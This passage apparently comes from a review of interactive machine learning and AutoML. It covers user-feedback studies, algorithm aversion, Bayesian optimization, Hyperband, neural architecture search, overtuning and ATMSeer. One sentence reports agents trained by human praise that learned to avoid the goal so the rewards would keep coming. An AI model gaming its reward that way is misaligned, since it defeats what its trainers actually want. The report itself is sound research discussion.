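The researchers had some good reasons for involving a person. There were too many possible combinations to try them all, so someone had to decide where to look. A person moving the pointer could also notice whether accuracy was high across a broad area or only at a single narrow peak, and might sensibly prefer a slightly lower score in the broad area because it was more likely to hold up on new images. But Talbot and colleagues didn't compare their participants with an automatic search over the same weights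 and divisions, so the study doesn't show how much human judgement added.

Some participants also felt that they hadn't learned much about the classifiers or the data. Few could work out why particular classes ended up in the same cluster. Participants could improve the result by watching the accuracy rise and fall, without knowing why a change had worked.

Another tool, ManiMatrix, let people use the confusion matrix to state which mistakes mattered most. According to Amershi and colleagues, users clicked to increase or decrease a type of error, and the program calculated new decision boundaries and showed how the other errors changed. Novices managed this quickly. A lender could use such a tool to ask for fewer missed defaults and see how many more good borrowers the model would turn away. This lets a person influence the model's objective more directly than examples alone would.

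### What the user meant

The clearest case for faster feedback in Amershi and colleagues' review is a project in which machine-learning practitioners helped biochemists sort protein structures into groups. The practitioners would bring a grouping to a meeting, where the biochemists might object that two proteins didn't belong together or that a group was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the settings, computed new groups and brought them to the next meeting.

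The biochemists understood proteins, but they could correct the groupings only through the practitioners, and only when the two groups met. With weekly meetings, ten rounds of correction would take more than two months. The practitioners also grew frustrated, and developed algorithms meant to let people examine many alternative groupings in one sitting.

Interactive tools made this kind of correction quick and opened it to people without technical training, but they also made it harder to say who was responsible for the result. Amershi and colleagues argue that user and system influence each other so closely that their contributions to the final model can't be separated. A Crayons classifier wouldn't exist without the user's paint, so the user certainly affected the model, but it is less certain that the effect was the one the user wanted.

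Sometimes the program misinterprets the user's input. Dudley and Kristensson describe ReGroup, a tool that helped people create groups of contacts on a social network. When a user picked someone from the list, the program treated the people they had skipped as examples of who didn't belong, even though the user might have overlooked a friend.

Amershi and colleagues report a case in which people trained software agents by giving them rewards. People tend to give more praise than criticism, and many agents designed to maximize long-term reward learned to avoid the goal because reaching it would have ended the task and stopped the praise.

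Users also adapt to the model. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) studied people training musical instruments that responded to gestures. The users learned to give clearer examples, but they also learned which models were easy to build, and some changed their plans accordingly. This may be a normal part of getting to know an instrument, but a lender who redefined "default" to make it easier to predict would have a model that no longer predicted what the lender originally wanted to know.

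A correction can make a model worse even when the program interprets it as the user intended. Wu, Weld and Heer found that letting people change the features of a text classifier did not improve it on average.

These problems are harder to notice because the user no longer sees the rule. Crayons still built a decision tree, but its users never looked at it. They could check only how the classifier behaved on the images in front of them. Compared with people who drew trees by hand, they gained control over the examples and labels but lost the choice of features and cuts.

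Fails and Olsen warned that a skin tracker needs training images with a variety of skin colours. A designer who trained one only on pictures of their own hand could keep painting until the overlay was perfect, but nothing on the screen would show that the tracker might fail on someone else's hand.

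## 2008–2023: What users' corrections did to models and to trust

Crayons users could show the program that an answer was wrong, but not why. By 2008, researchers were also letting people correct a classifier's reasons, for example by telling an email program which words to look for. Studies over the next fifteen years tested whether such corrections improved the models and whether people could tell how much influence they had.

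### Sorting email by keyword

For the 2008 paper *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues gave 43 students a program that sorted email into folders. For each message, it showed the ten keywords that had most influenced its choice. Students could pick another folder, add or delete keywords, and give a keyword more weight.

The messages came from Enron, an American energy company, whose staff had already filed them. The program learned from 50 messages, the students worked through up to 50 more, and the researchers tested the result on the remaining 1,051.

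Stumpf and colleagues had first treated users' keywords as strict constraints on the classifier. This either lowered accuracy or changed very little, so they turned the keywords into a second classifier. For each folder, it scored an unlabelled message by adding up the weights of the folder's keywords that appeared in the message. They then added the ten messages with the widest gap between their two highest folder scores to the training data, labelled with the highest-scoring folder. A student who put a heavy weight on "resume" could add several messages to the training data without having read them.

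To find out what the keywords contributed, the researchers compared this classifier with one trained only on the students' folder choices. Keywords improved accuracy for 18 of the 30 students with usable logs (60%). If keywords were as likely to hurt as to help, a result at least this favorable would still occur about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that keywords usually help. But the effect could be large in either direction, ranging from a gain of 45% to a loss of 47%.

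Students who spent longer between filing messages, or changed more folder assignments, tended to get better results, which suggests that taking care helped. The students were sorting strangers' mail and chose the same folder as the Enron employee only 64.2% of the time, so people would probably do better with their own mail.

Some of the instability came from having so little training data. One student's classifier sorted many messages from a folder called "Systems" correctly after 50 training examples, and almost none of them after the 51st.

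### Better on the screen, no better elsewhere

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested whether the improvement a user sees while editing a model carries over to new data. They asked 25 people who had studied machine learning or built models to edit a classifier that separated positive film reviews from negative ones. Each participant saw 56 words, one at a time, and decided whether the classifier should use each one. For each word, the screen showed ten short examples of its use and the model's score with and without it.

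That F1 score came from 100 validation reviews. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of relevant cases it flags. The researchers then tested the finished models on 2,500 reviews not used in the editing.

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the 100 validation reviews | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| F1 on the 2,500 test reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

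The study shows that a participant could watch the score rise and end up with a model that was no better. It doesn't show that editing harmed the models on average, because the drop on the test reviews is small enough to be chance.

With 100 validation reviews, a gain of 0.04 amounts to roughly four reviews. Suppose removing the word "plot" happens to correct the predictions for two reviews. The participant removes it, then judges the next word on the same 100 reviews, and so on 56 times. The model gradually overfits those reviews, much as an automated search can overfit its validation data, but here the process takes up a person's time.

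Reusing the reviews may not explain everything. Participants gave about three times as much weight to how positive or negative a word sounded as they gave to the score. They removed about 28 words each, and the score favoured removing 14 of these, compared with about 13 if they had ignored it completely. Wu and colleagues suspect a more general problem with people making local decisions. Someone looking at one word and ten snippets can't see how the word interacts with the model's other 6,000 or so features. Even for participants whose final model was better, the score went up and down along the way.

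To test more situations, the researchers simulated users in 97,200 runs, with three datasets, three kinds of classifier and different amounts of data. Some simulated users followed only the score, some only the tone of the words, and others a mixture. None of these approaches improved the models on average. Editing helped slightly when there were 500 examples but did slight harm when there were 5,000.

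### Counting the same evidence twice

A person's feedback can also contain information that the program already has. Suppose the program estimates from its training data that a word is probably relevant, and shows this estimate to a user who has no strong opinion. The estimate sways the user, who agrees with it. If the program treats that answer as new evidence, it counts the same training data twice.

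Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, proposed a remedy, which is to work out what the user knew before seeing the estimate. They assume that the user combines the two sources of information according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability. Written with odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't), the calculation is simple:

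strength of the user's own evidence = odds the user reports / odds the program showed

If the program shows 80%, the odds are 4. A user who also answers 80% has added no evidence, because 4 divided by 4 is 1, so the estimate stays at 80%. Without the correction, the program would multiply 4 by 4 and get odds of 16, or about 94%. If the user answers 90%, the odds are 9, and the user's own evidence has a strength of 9 divided by 4, or 2.25. The corrected estimate is 90%, while the uncorrected one would be about 97%.

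Daee and colleagues tested this with 48 people and analysed the answers of 45. Participants used sliders to judge how likely each of 70 words was to help predict the star rating of a kitchen product review. The sliders started at the program's estimate for 22 of them and at zero for the others. The program estimated a 20% chance that "heavy" was a useful word. People who saw this estimate gave an average answer of 36%, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

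On new reviews, the program's mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings) was 1.835 without feedback. Feedback from the 22 people who saw the estimates reduced it to 1.744, and the correction reduced it further to 1.705. The total improvement is modest, about 7%, but the correction helped with all 22 people.

It is less certain that the correction worked for the intended reason. Ten of the 22 said they hadn't paid much attention to the program's estimates, yet correcting their answers helped too. They may have been influenced without noticing, or the correction may have some other benefit. The correction also has a drawback for users, because someone who had their own good reasons for believing 80% would have no effect on the model if the program had already estimated 80%.

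### When corrections help

Feedback improved the model in Daee's experiment but not in Wu's. One likely reason is that Daee and colleagues had fewer training reviews (500) than words in the model (824), so the data alone left a lot uncertain. Their program also weighed each answer against the data, whereas Wu's removed a word as soon as the participant rejected it.

The amount of data also mattered in two experiments from 2020. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues used a classifier that separated hockey emails from baseball emails, training one version on 16 emails and another on 200. Some participants checked the classifier's label on each of 20 further emails, while others named the three words in each email that should matter most. The researchers applied this feedback after the study.

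| Training emails | Accuracy before feedback | After label feedback | After word feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| 200 | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Twenty newly labelled emails more than double a training set of 16 but add only a tenth to a set of 200. The stronger model also had fewer mistakes left to correct.

The main evidence for explained, editable models comes from EluciDebug, a text classifier that Kulesza and colleagues presented in 2015. As Smith-Renner and colleagues describe it, the program showed users which words had led to a prediction and what share of the data belonged to each class, and let them correct the prediction or the words. These users understood the classifier better and corrected its mistakes better than people using a system with no explanations and no way to correct the words. According to Wu and colleagues, the classifier's F1 score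 generally rose as users gave more feedback.

The EluciDebug study shows that users' edits can be worthwhile, but its comparison changed both the explanations and the amount of control users had, so it can't separate their effects. In the hockey and baseball experiments, explanations made almost no difference to how much people's feedback improved the model. Wu and colleagues also list EluciDebug among the systems that had no separate validation data, so users may have overfitted the data used to measure their success.

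People may be more useful when they judge whole models than when they adjust small parts of them. *Local Decision Pitfalls* recommends giving users an overview before asking for changes, and having them check the training data and analyse errors. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of research on business forecasting, reports that people don't always choose the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst.

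### A change of two percentiles

Letting people make changes can affect whether they use a model at all, even when the changes do little for accuracy. Many people prefer their own forecasts to those of a more accurate algorithm, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether a little control would reduce this aversion in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.

In one experiment, 816 people predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model or rely on their own judgement. The researchers told them that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some participants had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust each one within a limit.

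| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment among those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | n/a |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Even if someone moved every forecast two percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall only from 17.5 to 15.5. Yet this option attracted almost as many people as one that allowed five times as much change, and the difference was well within what chance could produce. The published version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* concludes that people wanted some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more of it.

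Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts made better forecasts on average, mainly because they were more likely to use the model. In a sense, they did better by giving up control, since someone who rejected the model could set each forecast anywhere on the scale, while someone who accepted it with a limit of two percentiles could barely change its forecasts. The adjustments changed only individual forecasts, not the model itself.

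Giving people more freedom to change a model's forecasts could cancel the benefit. In another experiment, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and one group could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with anything they liked. In that group, 77% chose to use the model, compared with 47% of those who couldn't change it. But the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, partly because people who replaced forecasts often chose numbers far from the model's.

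Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) extended this research from letting people adjust a model's forecasts to letting them help decide how the model is built. They only partly reproduced the earlier result about adjusting forecasts and noted that it was hard to replicate. People were more willing to use the model when they could choose the training algorithm, but not when they could change the inputs. Giving them control over both how the model was built and what it forecast worked no better than giving them control over one.

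The result for inputs counts against treating people's willingness to use a model as a measure of their control over it. Choosing the inputs can affect every prediction the model makes, while adjusting a forecast affects only that forecast. If willingness followed real influence, changing the inputs should have had a considerable effect on it.

Later work also points to the feeling of control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) concludes that a tangible sense of control may do more to overcome aversion to algorithms than showing people how a model works. In *User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration*, Li, Lefebvre and colleagues asked 41 participants what facts about themselves an AI should consider when predicting their salary. Twenty-five said they would prefer a version that used their suggestions, although their belief in its accuracy didn't change. The AI was hypothetical,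 so the suggestions had not improved any actual predictions.

### Feedback that changed nothing

Participants in Smith-Renner and colleagues' two experiments gave their opinions before the researchers had applied any feedback. Each experiment had 180 participants, who reviewed 20 emails. One group gave no feedback to the model, another checked its labels, and a third suggested words. Half of each group also saw which words had influenced each prediction. The researchers told the groups giving feedback that the model would use it after the last email.

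With the weaker model, people who gave feedback were less frustrated and trusted the model more, even though the model was the same. Explanations had the opposite effect, largely because they exposed the model's poor reasoning. With the stronger model, asking people to suggest words without giving them an explanation lowered their trust compared with not asking for feedback.

Many people expected the weaker model to improve whether or not they had given it feedback. After reviewing the emails, 76% of those who had suggested words expected it to do better on new emails, compared with 59% of those who had checked labels and 47% of those who had given no feedback. Some thought such programs improve simply through use. Only 13% of the no-feedback group explained that the model had nothing to learn from.

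In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) used a system that couldn't learn. They drew boxes around faces in 90 photographs themselves, and 153 participants reviewed the boxes in three rounds of 30 photographs, believing that a face detector had drawn them. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Each participant saw 18 mistakes in total.

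In half of the study's conditions, participants only marked each result as right or wrong. In the other half, they also corrected the boxes, then waited 45 seconds after each round while the system supposedly learned from their corrections.

Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effects were fairly small. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it seemed to respond to their corrections. They suggest that correcting a mistake takes effort and makes the mistake easier to remember, while people pass quickly over a correct result.

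Users who saw accuracy rise were also more convinced that the system was using their corrections properly than those who saw no change. The system wasn't using the corrections at all, but these users had seen results improve after making them and reasonably assumed that the corrections were the cause.

Feedback raised trust in one study and lowered it in the other. The difference may be partly due to effort, since confirming that an email is about hockey is much easier than redrawing boxes on a photograph. The studies also differed in the quality of the model and in their questions about trust. Feedback had no effect on the model in either study, so changes to the model cannot explain the changes in trust.

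### What satisfaction and trust can show

Satisfaction and trust are still worth measuring. A lender gains nothing from an accurate credit model that its staff refuse to use, and people who find correcting a model frustrating will probably stop doing it. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies benefited from a small amount of control because it persuaded them to use a better forecast than their own.

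In the email experiment of 2008, 16 of the 43 students said that the program learned too little from them, and 12 said that it learned too much. The classifiers were so unstable that a small edit to one keyword could turn most of the inbox red, the color that marked messages when the program's choice of folder changed. Both complaints may therefore have been accurate, but Stumpf and colleagues didn't report whether the students who felt ignored had less effect on the program than the others.

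Measuring the effect of each person's feedback means comparing their model with the one they would have got without it. Asking people beforehand what difference they expected would also show how well they understood their own influence. Smith-Renner and colleagues collected most of this information but reported expectations and actual improvements as group averages, so their results don't show whether the people who expected the most improvement had contributed the most.

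Feedback can also change a model a great deal and make it worse. The student whose keywords cut accuracy by 47% had more influence than most, but presumably didn't want that result. An undo button helps only if people can recognise the damage. The students undid just 1.32% of their keyword changes, and were more likely to undo an edit when it had visibly sent many messages to the wrong folders. Wu and colleagues' participants would have had little reason to undo anything, since the score they saw was rising.

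## 2011–2018: Automated search takes over the choice of model

By 2012, Weka, the software collection that includes UserClassifier, also offered 39 algorithms that built classifiers without any drawing. Users had to choose an algorithm and set its hyperparameters. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues observed in *Auto-WEKA* (2012) that many users chose by reputation and left the settings at their defaults. This could work badly, since no single algorithm did well on all 21 datasets they tested. On one dataset, the best of the 39 at its default settings got 4.93% of the test cases wrong, and the worst got 99.24% wrong.

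### One formula for both choices

Thornton and colleagues proposed that software should choose the algorithm and its settings together. They called this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization problem, or CASH:

A\*, λ\* ∈ arg min over A in 𝒜 and λ in Λ(A) of (1/k) Σ L(A, λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ)

Here 𝒜 is the set of algorithms, and Λ(A) contains the settings that the search may try for algorithm A. The rest of the formula is cross-validation with k parts, where L is the loss on one part, Vᵢ, after training on the others, Tᵢ. The search selects the candidate with the lowest average loss. In Auto-WEKA, the loss was the share of cases that the model got wrong.

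Auto-WEKA treated the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter. Other hyperparameters matter only after certain choices, as tree depth does only when the algorithm builds trees. Including the settings for choosing features, Auto-WEKA had 786 hyperparameters. Even with at most ten values for each, there would be over 10⁴⁷ combinations. A search can try only a tiny fraction of them, so how it picks the next one matters a great deal.

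### How Bayesian optimization picks the next trial

Auto-WEKA relied on two forms of Bayesian optimization from 2011, SMAC and TPE, that could handle this kind of branching search space. SMAC works like this:

1. It runs a few initial trials and records the validation error of each.
2. It fits a surrogate model, which predicts the error of settings it hasn't tried. SMAC's surrogate is a collection of decision trees. Their average gives the predicted error, μ, and their disagreement gives the uncertainty, σ.
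3. It computes an acquisition function, which measures how useful each possible trial would be.
4. It runs the most useful trial, adds the result to the record and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The acquisition function in Auto-WEKA is expected improvement:

EI = σ · [u · Φ(u) + φ(u)], where u = (c − μ) / σ

In this formula, c is the lowest error so far, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at u, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of u. EI is the average amount by which a trial would improve on the current best, counting a worse result as zero. A bad trial wastes only time, because the search keeps the best model so far.

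Suppose a lender is tuning one hyperparameter, the depth of a decision tree. Trees of depth 2, 6 and 12 have had validation errors of 24%, 20% and 23%, so c is 20. For three untried depths, the surrogate might give these predictions:

| Depth | Predicted error (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.2% | 0.5 points | 0.12 points |
| 8 | 20.5% | 1.5 points | 0.38 points |
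| 20 | 25.0% | 4.0 points | 0.20 points |

Depth 5 has the best predicted result, but the search tries depth 8. Depth 5 is so close to depth 6 that their results will probably be about the same, while depth 8 has a fair chance of being clearly better. Even depth 20 is more worth trying than depth 5, because so little is known about it.

If the error at depth 8 turns out to be 19%, the lowest so far, the expected improvement at depth 20 drops to 0.12 points even if the prediction there stays the same. The surrogate can also be wrong, so SMAC picks every second candidate at random.

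Apart from those random picks, the choice depends only on earlier scores. A credit officer may know that a tree of depth 20 would be impossible to explain to an applicant, but the formula has no term for that. Later methods let people specify where they expect good settings to be.

### From Weka to neural networks

Thornton and colleagues ran Auto-WEKA four times in parallel on each dataset, for 30 hours per run. They compared it with two simpler methods: choosing the best of the 39 algorithms at their default settings, and a random search that used 400 hours of computing on average. Auto-WEKA had the lowest test error on 15 of the 21 datasets, including the 11 largest, tied on three and lost on three.

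Auto-sklearn followed in 2015, built on scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. In *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*, Feurer, Klein and colleagues defined AutoML as producing predictions for a new dataset "without human input" and within a fixed computing budget. Their basic search did significantly better than Auto-WEKA on 6 of the same 21 datasets and worse on 3. They then automated two more steps. The software compared a new dataset with 140 old ones and began with settings that had worked on the 25 most similar. At the end, it combined many of the models it had trained instead of keeping only the best one.

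Both additions improved results in one-hour runs, and auto-sklearn won the first phase of a public AutoML competition. The benefit of learning from old datasets has been harder to confirm. *AutoMLBench* (2022) reports about the same average performance with and without it. In the first competition, auto-sklearn's developers failed one track because describing the new dataset took too long. For the second, which they also won, they replaced this step with a fixed list of settings to try first, as *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2020) explains. They had also customised the software for both competitions, according to *AMLB* (2022), so some of the credit for the wins belongs to people who worked on it beforehand.

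*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) automated a different decision, when to stop training a candidate. If full training takes 81 rounds, Hyperband might train 81 random candidates for one round each, then the best 27 for three rounds, the best nine for nine rounds, the best three for 27, and the last one for all 81. That takes 405 rounds, compared with 6,561 for training every candidate in full.

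A candidate that learns slowly but ends up best may be discarded at the first cut. Hyperband therefore repeats the process with fewer candidates and longer minimum training, down to a group of five that all get the full 81 rounds. Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular forms of Bayesian optimization on a range of problems. The user had to set only two numbers, the most training a candidate could get and the share of candidates to discard at each cut.

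Neural architecture search extended automation to the design of neural networks, which had taken experts a lot of time. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, the controller, to generate descriptions of other networks. The software built and trained each network described, then used that network's validation accuracy as the controller's reward. This made the controller more likely to generate designs similar to the successful ones.

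After the search had tried 12,800 networks, its best design had a test error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best comparable network designed by people had an error of 3.74%. The difference is nine of the 10,000 test images, so it is fair to say that the search matched the experts. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the search needed 800 graphics processors for two weeks, or about 31 years on one processor. In 2018 a method called ENAS made such searches faster by letting candidate networks share their trained weights.

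Zoph and Le still shaped the result by specifying which filter sizes the controller could choose from and when the networks should get deeper. After the search, they tuned the best network's learning rate and other training settings.

### Automated search on tables today

The choice of model for data in tables, such as loan records, has changed again. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets, in about 25 million runs, and found that some neural networks matched or beat boosted trees, the family that includes Tiwari's credit model. Among these networks were tabular foundation models, which learn in advance, mostly from artificial tables, and can then make predictions for a new table in a single pass. This leaves much less to tune.

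The strongest results now come from searching over the steps around the model, such as cleaning the data and creating features. In *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents rewrote these steps and left the foundation model itself unchanged. Five versions of this system took the top five places on TabArena's 51 datasets, and two of them beat AutoGluon, a leading conventional AutoML system, on about 90% of the test splits. On a dataset about the noise of aircraft wings, the agents identified the physical quantities from the column names and added standard acoustics formulas, which would have taken an engineer in 2015. This cut the error from 1.073 to 0.888. Automated search has thus moved into data preparation, where people used to contribute most of their subject knowledge.

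### What people decided, and when

In the Auto-WEKA experiments, people made their main decisions before the search began:

| Decision | What Thornton and colleagues chose |
|---|---|
| Data | 21 existing datasets, with their labels |
| Objective | The share of cases misclassified, with every mistake counting the same |
| Search space | 39 algorithms, 11 methods for choosing features, 786 hyperparameters |
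| Budget | Four runs of 30 hours, with limits on memory and on training time per model |

Some of these choices are easy to overlook. A model that needed more than 3 gigabytes of memory received an error rate of 100%. One of the datasets, GermanCredit, concerns loan applicants, and the objective treated a missed default and a wrongly refused borrower as equally bad. A lender who used the tool unchanged would have accepted that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

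Users therefore inherited many decisions from developers. Feurer and colleagues pointed out that AutoML relieves users of detailed choices, such as which model to use, but creates new ones, such as how to divide computing time among candidates. They automated those choices too. Even so, Khuat and colleagues judged that few systems could run unattended once they had their inputs, and many vendors still offered technical support behind the scenes.

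Once the search was running, a user could do little except stop it, or change the search space and start again. The search used only scores, so it could not take in an observation such as "these models are too complicated." Users also had little to look at, since nobody can picture a surrogate with 786 dimensions. They could have little time to intervene, too, as in the second competition, which gave the software less than 20 minutes to deliver its predictions. Tools for watching and steering a search, such as ATMSeer, came later.

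That left the end of the run, when the user received a model and a score and could accept or reject them.

### Why the best score is too good

The winning model's score is a poor basis for that decision. Suppose a search tries 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on 1,000 validation cases. By chance, each score will typically be off by about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 scores will be about two and a half times that amount above the true accuracy, at roughly 83%. With 10 models it would be about 82%, and with 1,000 about 84%.

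If the lender's current model is right 81% of the time, a reviewer who compares the two numbers will approve a worse replacement. The reviewer could not detect the problem by examining the winning model. They would need to know how many candidates the search tried, or see the winner's score on test data.

In practice the effect is usually smaller than in this example, because a search scores its candidates on the same cases and similar models tend to make the same mistakes. But it can be large when data are scarce. On GermanCredit, Auto-WEKA's SMAC version reached a cross-validation error of 19.59%, compared with 22.45% for the best algorithm at its default settings. On the 300 test loans, its error was 28.33%, compared with 27.33% for the default. The difference is only three loans, so the search may not have done any harm. But the three-point improvement a reviewer would have seen in cross-validation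 did not appear on the test loans, and both models did much worse there than their cross-validation scores suggested.

An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean that the search chose badly. In the example of the 100 equal models, any choice would have been as good as any other. Schneider and colleagues therefore separate the gap between a model's validation and test errors from what they call overtuning, where the search gives up a better model for one that only looks better:

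overtuning = test error of the final choice − lowest test error of any model that led during the search

They also divide this by the largest improvement over the starting model that any leader achieved. For example, if the starting model has a test error of 25%, a later leader reaches 20%, and the final choice has 21%, the search has lost one of the five points it gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the starting model, as in the roughly 10% of runs mentioned earlier.

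Overtuning varied widely between the collections of tuning runs that they reanalysed. One collection showed almost none, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs. In a closer analysis of searches on 500 to 5,000 cases, they found that overtuning became more likely as the search went on, though the increase levelled off. It was less likely with more data, and with repeated cross-validation instead of a single validation set. Overtuning was slightly more common with Bayesian optimization than with random search, but less severe.

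So a bigger budget isn't always safer. Repeated cross-validation helps but takes more computing time. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which holding back extra data just to choose the best candidate made the final models worse, because it left less data for the search.

### For and against leaving people out

Speed is the most obvious argument for full automation. Auto-WEKA found good models in 120 hours of computing with hardly any human work, and by 2020 auto-sklearn did better in ten minutes than its first version had in an hour. A search is also easier to reproduce than a series of hunches, since anyone with the same data, code and random seed can run it again. But a search that stops after 30 hours tests more candidates on a faster computer and may return a different model.

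Automation also avoids some human weaknesses, such as favouring an algorithm because it is famous or getting tired after many trials. People who tune by hand can overfit too, as the participants who edited film-review classifiers did, and they rarely record how many versions they tried.

By 2024, some of AutoML's own developers shared practitioners' objections to it. Hutter, who had worked on both Auto-WEKA and auto-sklearn, co-wrote *Position* (Lindauer, Karl and colleagues, 2024), which criticises AutoML tools for working as a "press-the-button-once system". *Position* argues that practitioners often don't know all their constraints and preferences in advance, and discover them by discussing early results with experts in the subject. Many also care about qualities that are hard to put into a single score, such as whether a model is fair or easy to understand. Some users interviewed in earlier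 studies went back to building models by hand when the stakes were high.

Lindauer and colleagues believe that people and automated search have complementary strengths and would do better together, but their position paper doesn't test that claim. Their criticism, however, doesn't depend on people being good at choosing the next trial. A search can do that better than any person and still optimize for the wrong thing, because someone had to fix the objective and the search space before seeing any results.

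A lender might learn after 30 hours that the winning model relies on the college default rate that Earnest agreed to stop using. With a tool of this kind, the lender can only remove the variable and start again. The old scores are of limited use because they came from models that could include that variable.

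## 2019–2024: Tools for watching and redirecting the search

People who distrusted the result of an automated search tended to run it for longer. In *ATMSeer*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2019) attributed this habit to how little the tools revealed. Users couldn't tell whether the search had covered every algorithm, run long enough or missed a suitable model, so they raised the computing budget as far as they could. This used up computing time and increased the chance of selecting a model that only looked good.

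Wang and colleagues built ATMSeer, a program that displayed the models a search had tried and let the user redirect the search. Displaying a search and letting the user redirect it are separate improvements, though researchers often treat them as one. A person can watch a search without being able to change it, or change its settings without understanding what they do, and people who used AutoML at work later described both problems.

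### How ATMSeer works

Before designing the program, Wang and colleagues interviewed six people who built models. Three were machine-learning experts, and the others worked in biology, urban planning and finance. They cared about three decisions. They wanted to change the search space. One of them, for example, knew which algorithm usually did well on their protein data. They also wanted to decide when to stop, weighing the scores so far against the cost of continuing. Finally, they wanted to choose the final model themselves, because the top-scoring one might be very sensitive to small changes in its settings.

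ATMSeer ran on top of ATM, an existing AutoML system, and covered 14 algorithms. An overview gave the best score, the number of models tried and the share of algorithms covered so far. The user could then look at the search at three levels of detail:

| Level | What the user saw | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The spread of scores for each algorithm | Which algorithms the search could try |
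| Version of an algorithm | A row of boxes for each version, one box per model, taller for better scores | Which versions it could try |
| Single setting | Scores plotted against the setting's value, and which values the search had tried most | The range of values it could try |

A version of an algorithm, or "hyperpartition", fixes the settings that aren't numbers. For example, one version of a tree algorithm might use the Gini index to choose its splits, and another might use a different measure. The user could pause the search, make a change on the same screen and resume where it had stopped.

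The display showed which models the search had tried, but not why it had picked them. The controls covered three decisions, none of which involved the data, the features or the objective. A lender could have paused the search and ruled out trees too deep to explain to an applicant, but would have had to start again to remove a variable such as the college default rate.

### One expert against twenty unattended searches

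Two AutoML experts tried the program. One wanted a model to detect bladder cancer from 559 patient records. The ten best of 250 models were almost tied, with F1 scores from 0.936 to 0.939. He chose nearest-neighbour classification because it had scored well at most settings. This was a sensible use of the display, but Wang and colleagues didn't test his choice on new patients.

The other expert redirected a search on an artificial dataset of 1,000 cases. He noticed that the search had tried extra-trees, which combines many partly random decision trees, only three times, although its best score was close to the best overall. After restricting the search to extra-trees, he saw that the models did better when each split could consider at least 70% of the features. His own experience suggested about 30%, but he followed the plot.

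| Search space | Models tried so far | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| All algorithms | 150 | 0.887 |
| Extra-trees only | 180 | 0.906 |
| Extra-trees, with 70–100% of features at each split | 230 | 0.922 |

Wang and colleagues then ran 20 searches of 250 models each with nobody intervening. Six of them got above 0.91, and none got above 0.92.

This is the study's only evidence that redirecting a search leads to a better model, and it is weak. The scores came from the same cross-validation that guided the search, so they don't show how well the model would do on new cases. Even if the expert had made no difference, his run would have ranked first among the 21 about 5% of the time.

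He may also have been making up for a fault in ATM. On a similar dataset, the experts noticed from the display that ATM tried some algorithms too rarely. ATM treated each version of an algorithm as a separate candidate for trials, so algorithms with few versions, such as extra-trees with only two, got few trials. A better search might not have needed his help. But one of the two experts had helped develop ATM, and when a tool's developers watch a search, what they notice can lead to changes that benefit every later user.

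### Thirteen students choose a credit model

The user study had 13 participants, all graduate students with some experience of machine learning or data science but none of AutoML. In sessions of about 40 minutes, they looked for a good model for the German credit data, which covers 1,000 loan applicants. Auto-WEKA's cross-validation gains on the same data had not carried over to the test loans. Participants also answered questions about a finished search on other data.

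Ten of the 13 participants narrowed the search in steps, first picking two or three algorithms and later adjusting a finer detail, such as the range of a setting. Only seven opened the most detailed view. When deciding whether to continue, nine considered the spread of scores and nine the share of algorithms covered, while only five considered the best score. So participants used the kind of information whose absence had led people to buy more computing time.

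In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six more experienced participants tried 117 models on average, and the seven novices tried 97.5. The researchers concluded that experts were more willing to extend a search, but individuals varied so much that a difference of this size is weak evidence for that.

Participants answered 99 of 104 factual questions about the display correctly. Eleven were confident in the model they had chosen, and twelve would use ATMSeer again. But the study didn't measure whether their models were better than those an unattended search would have picked. Wang and colleagues also decided not to compare ATMSeer with a plainer interface. They considered the comparison unfair because the plainer interface gave users too little information to act on, but it would have shown how much the extra information helped.

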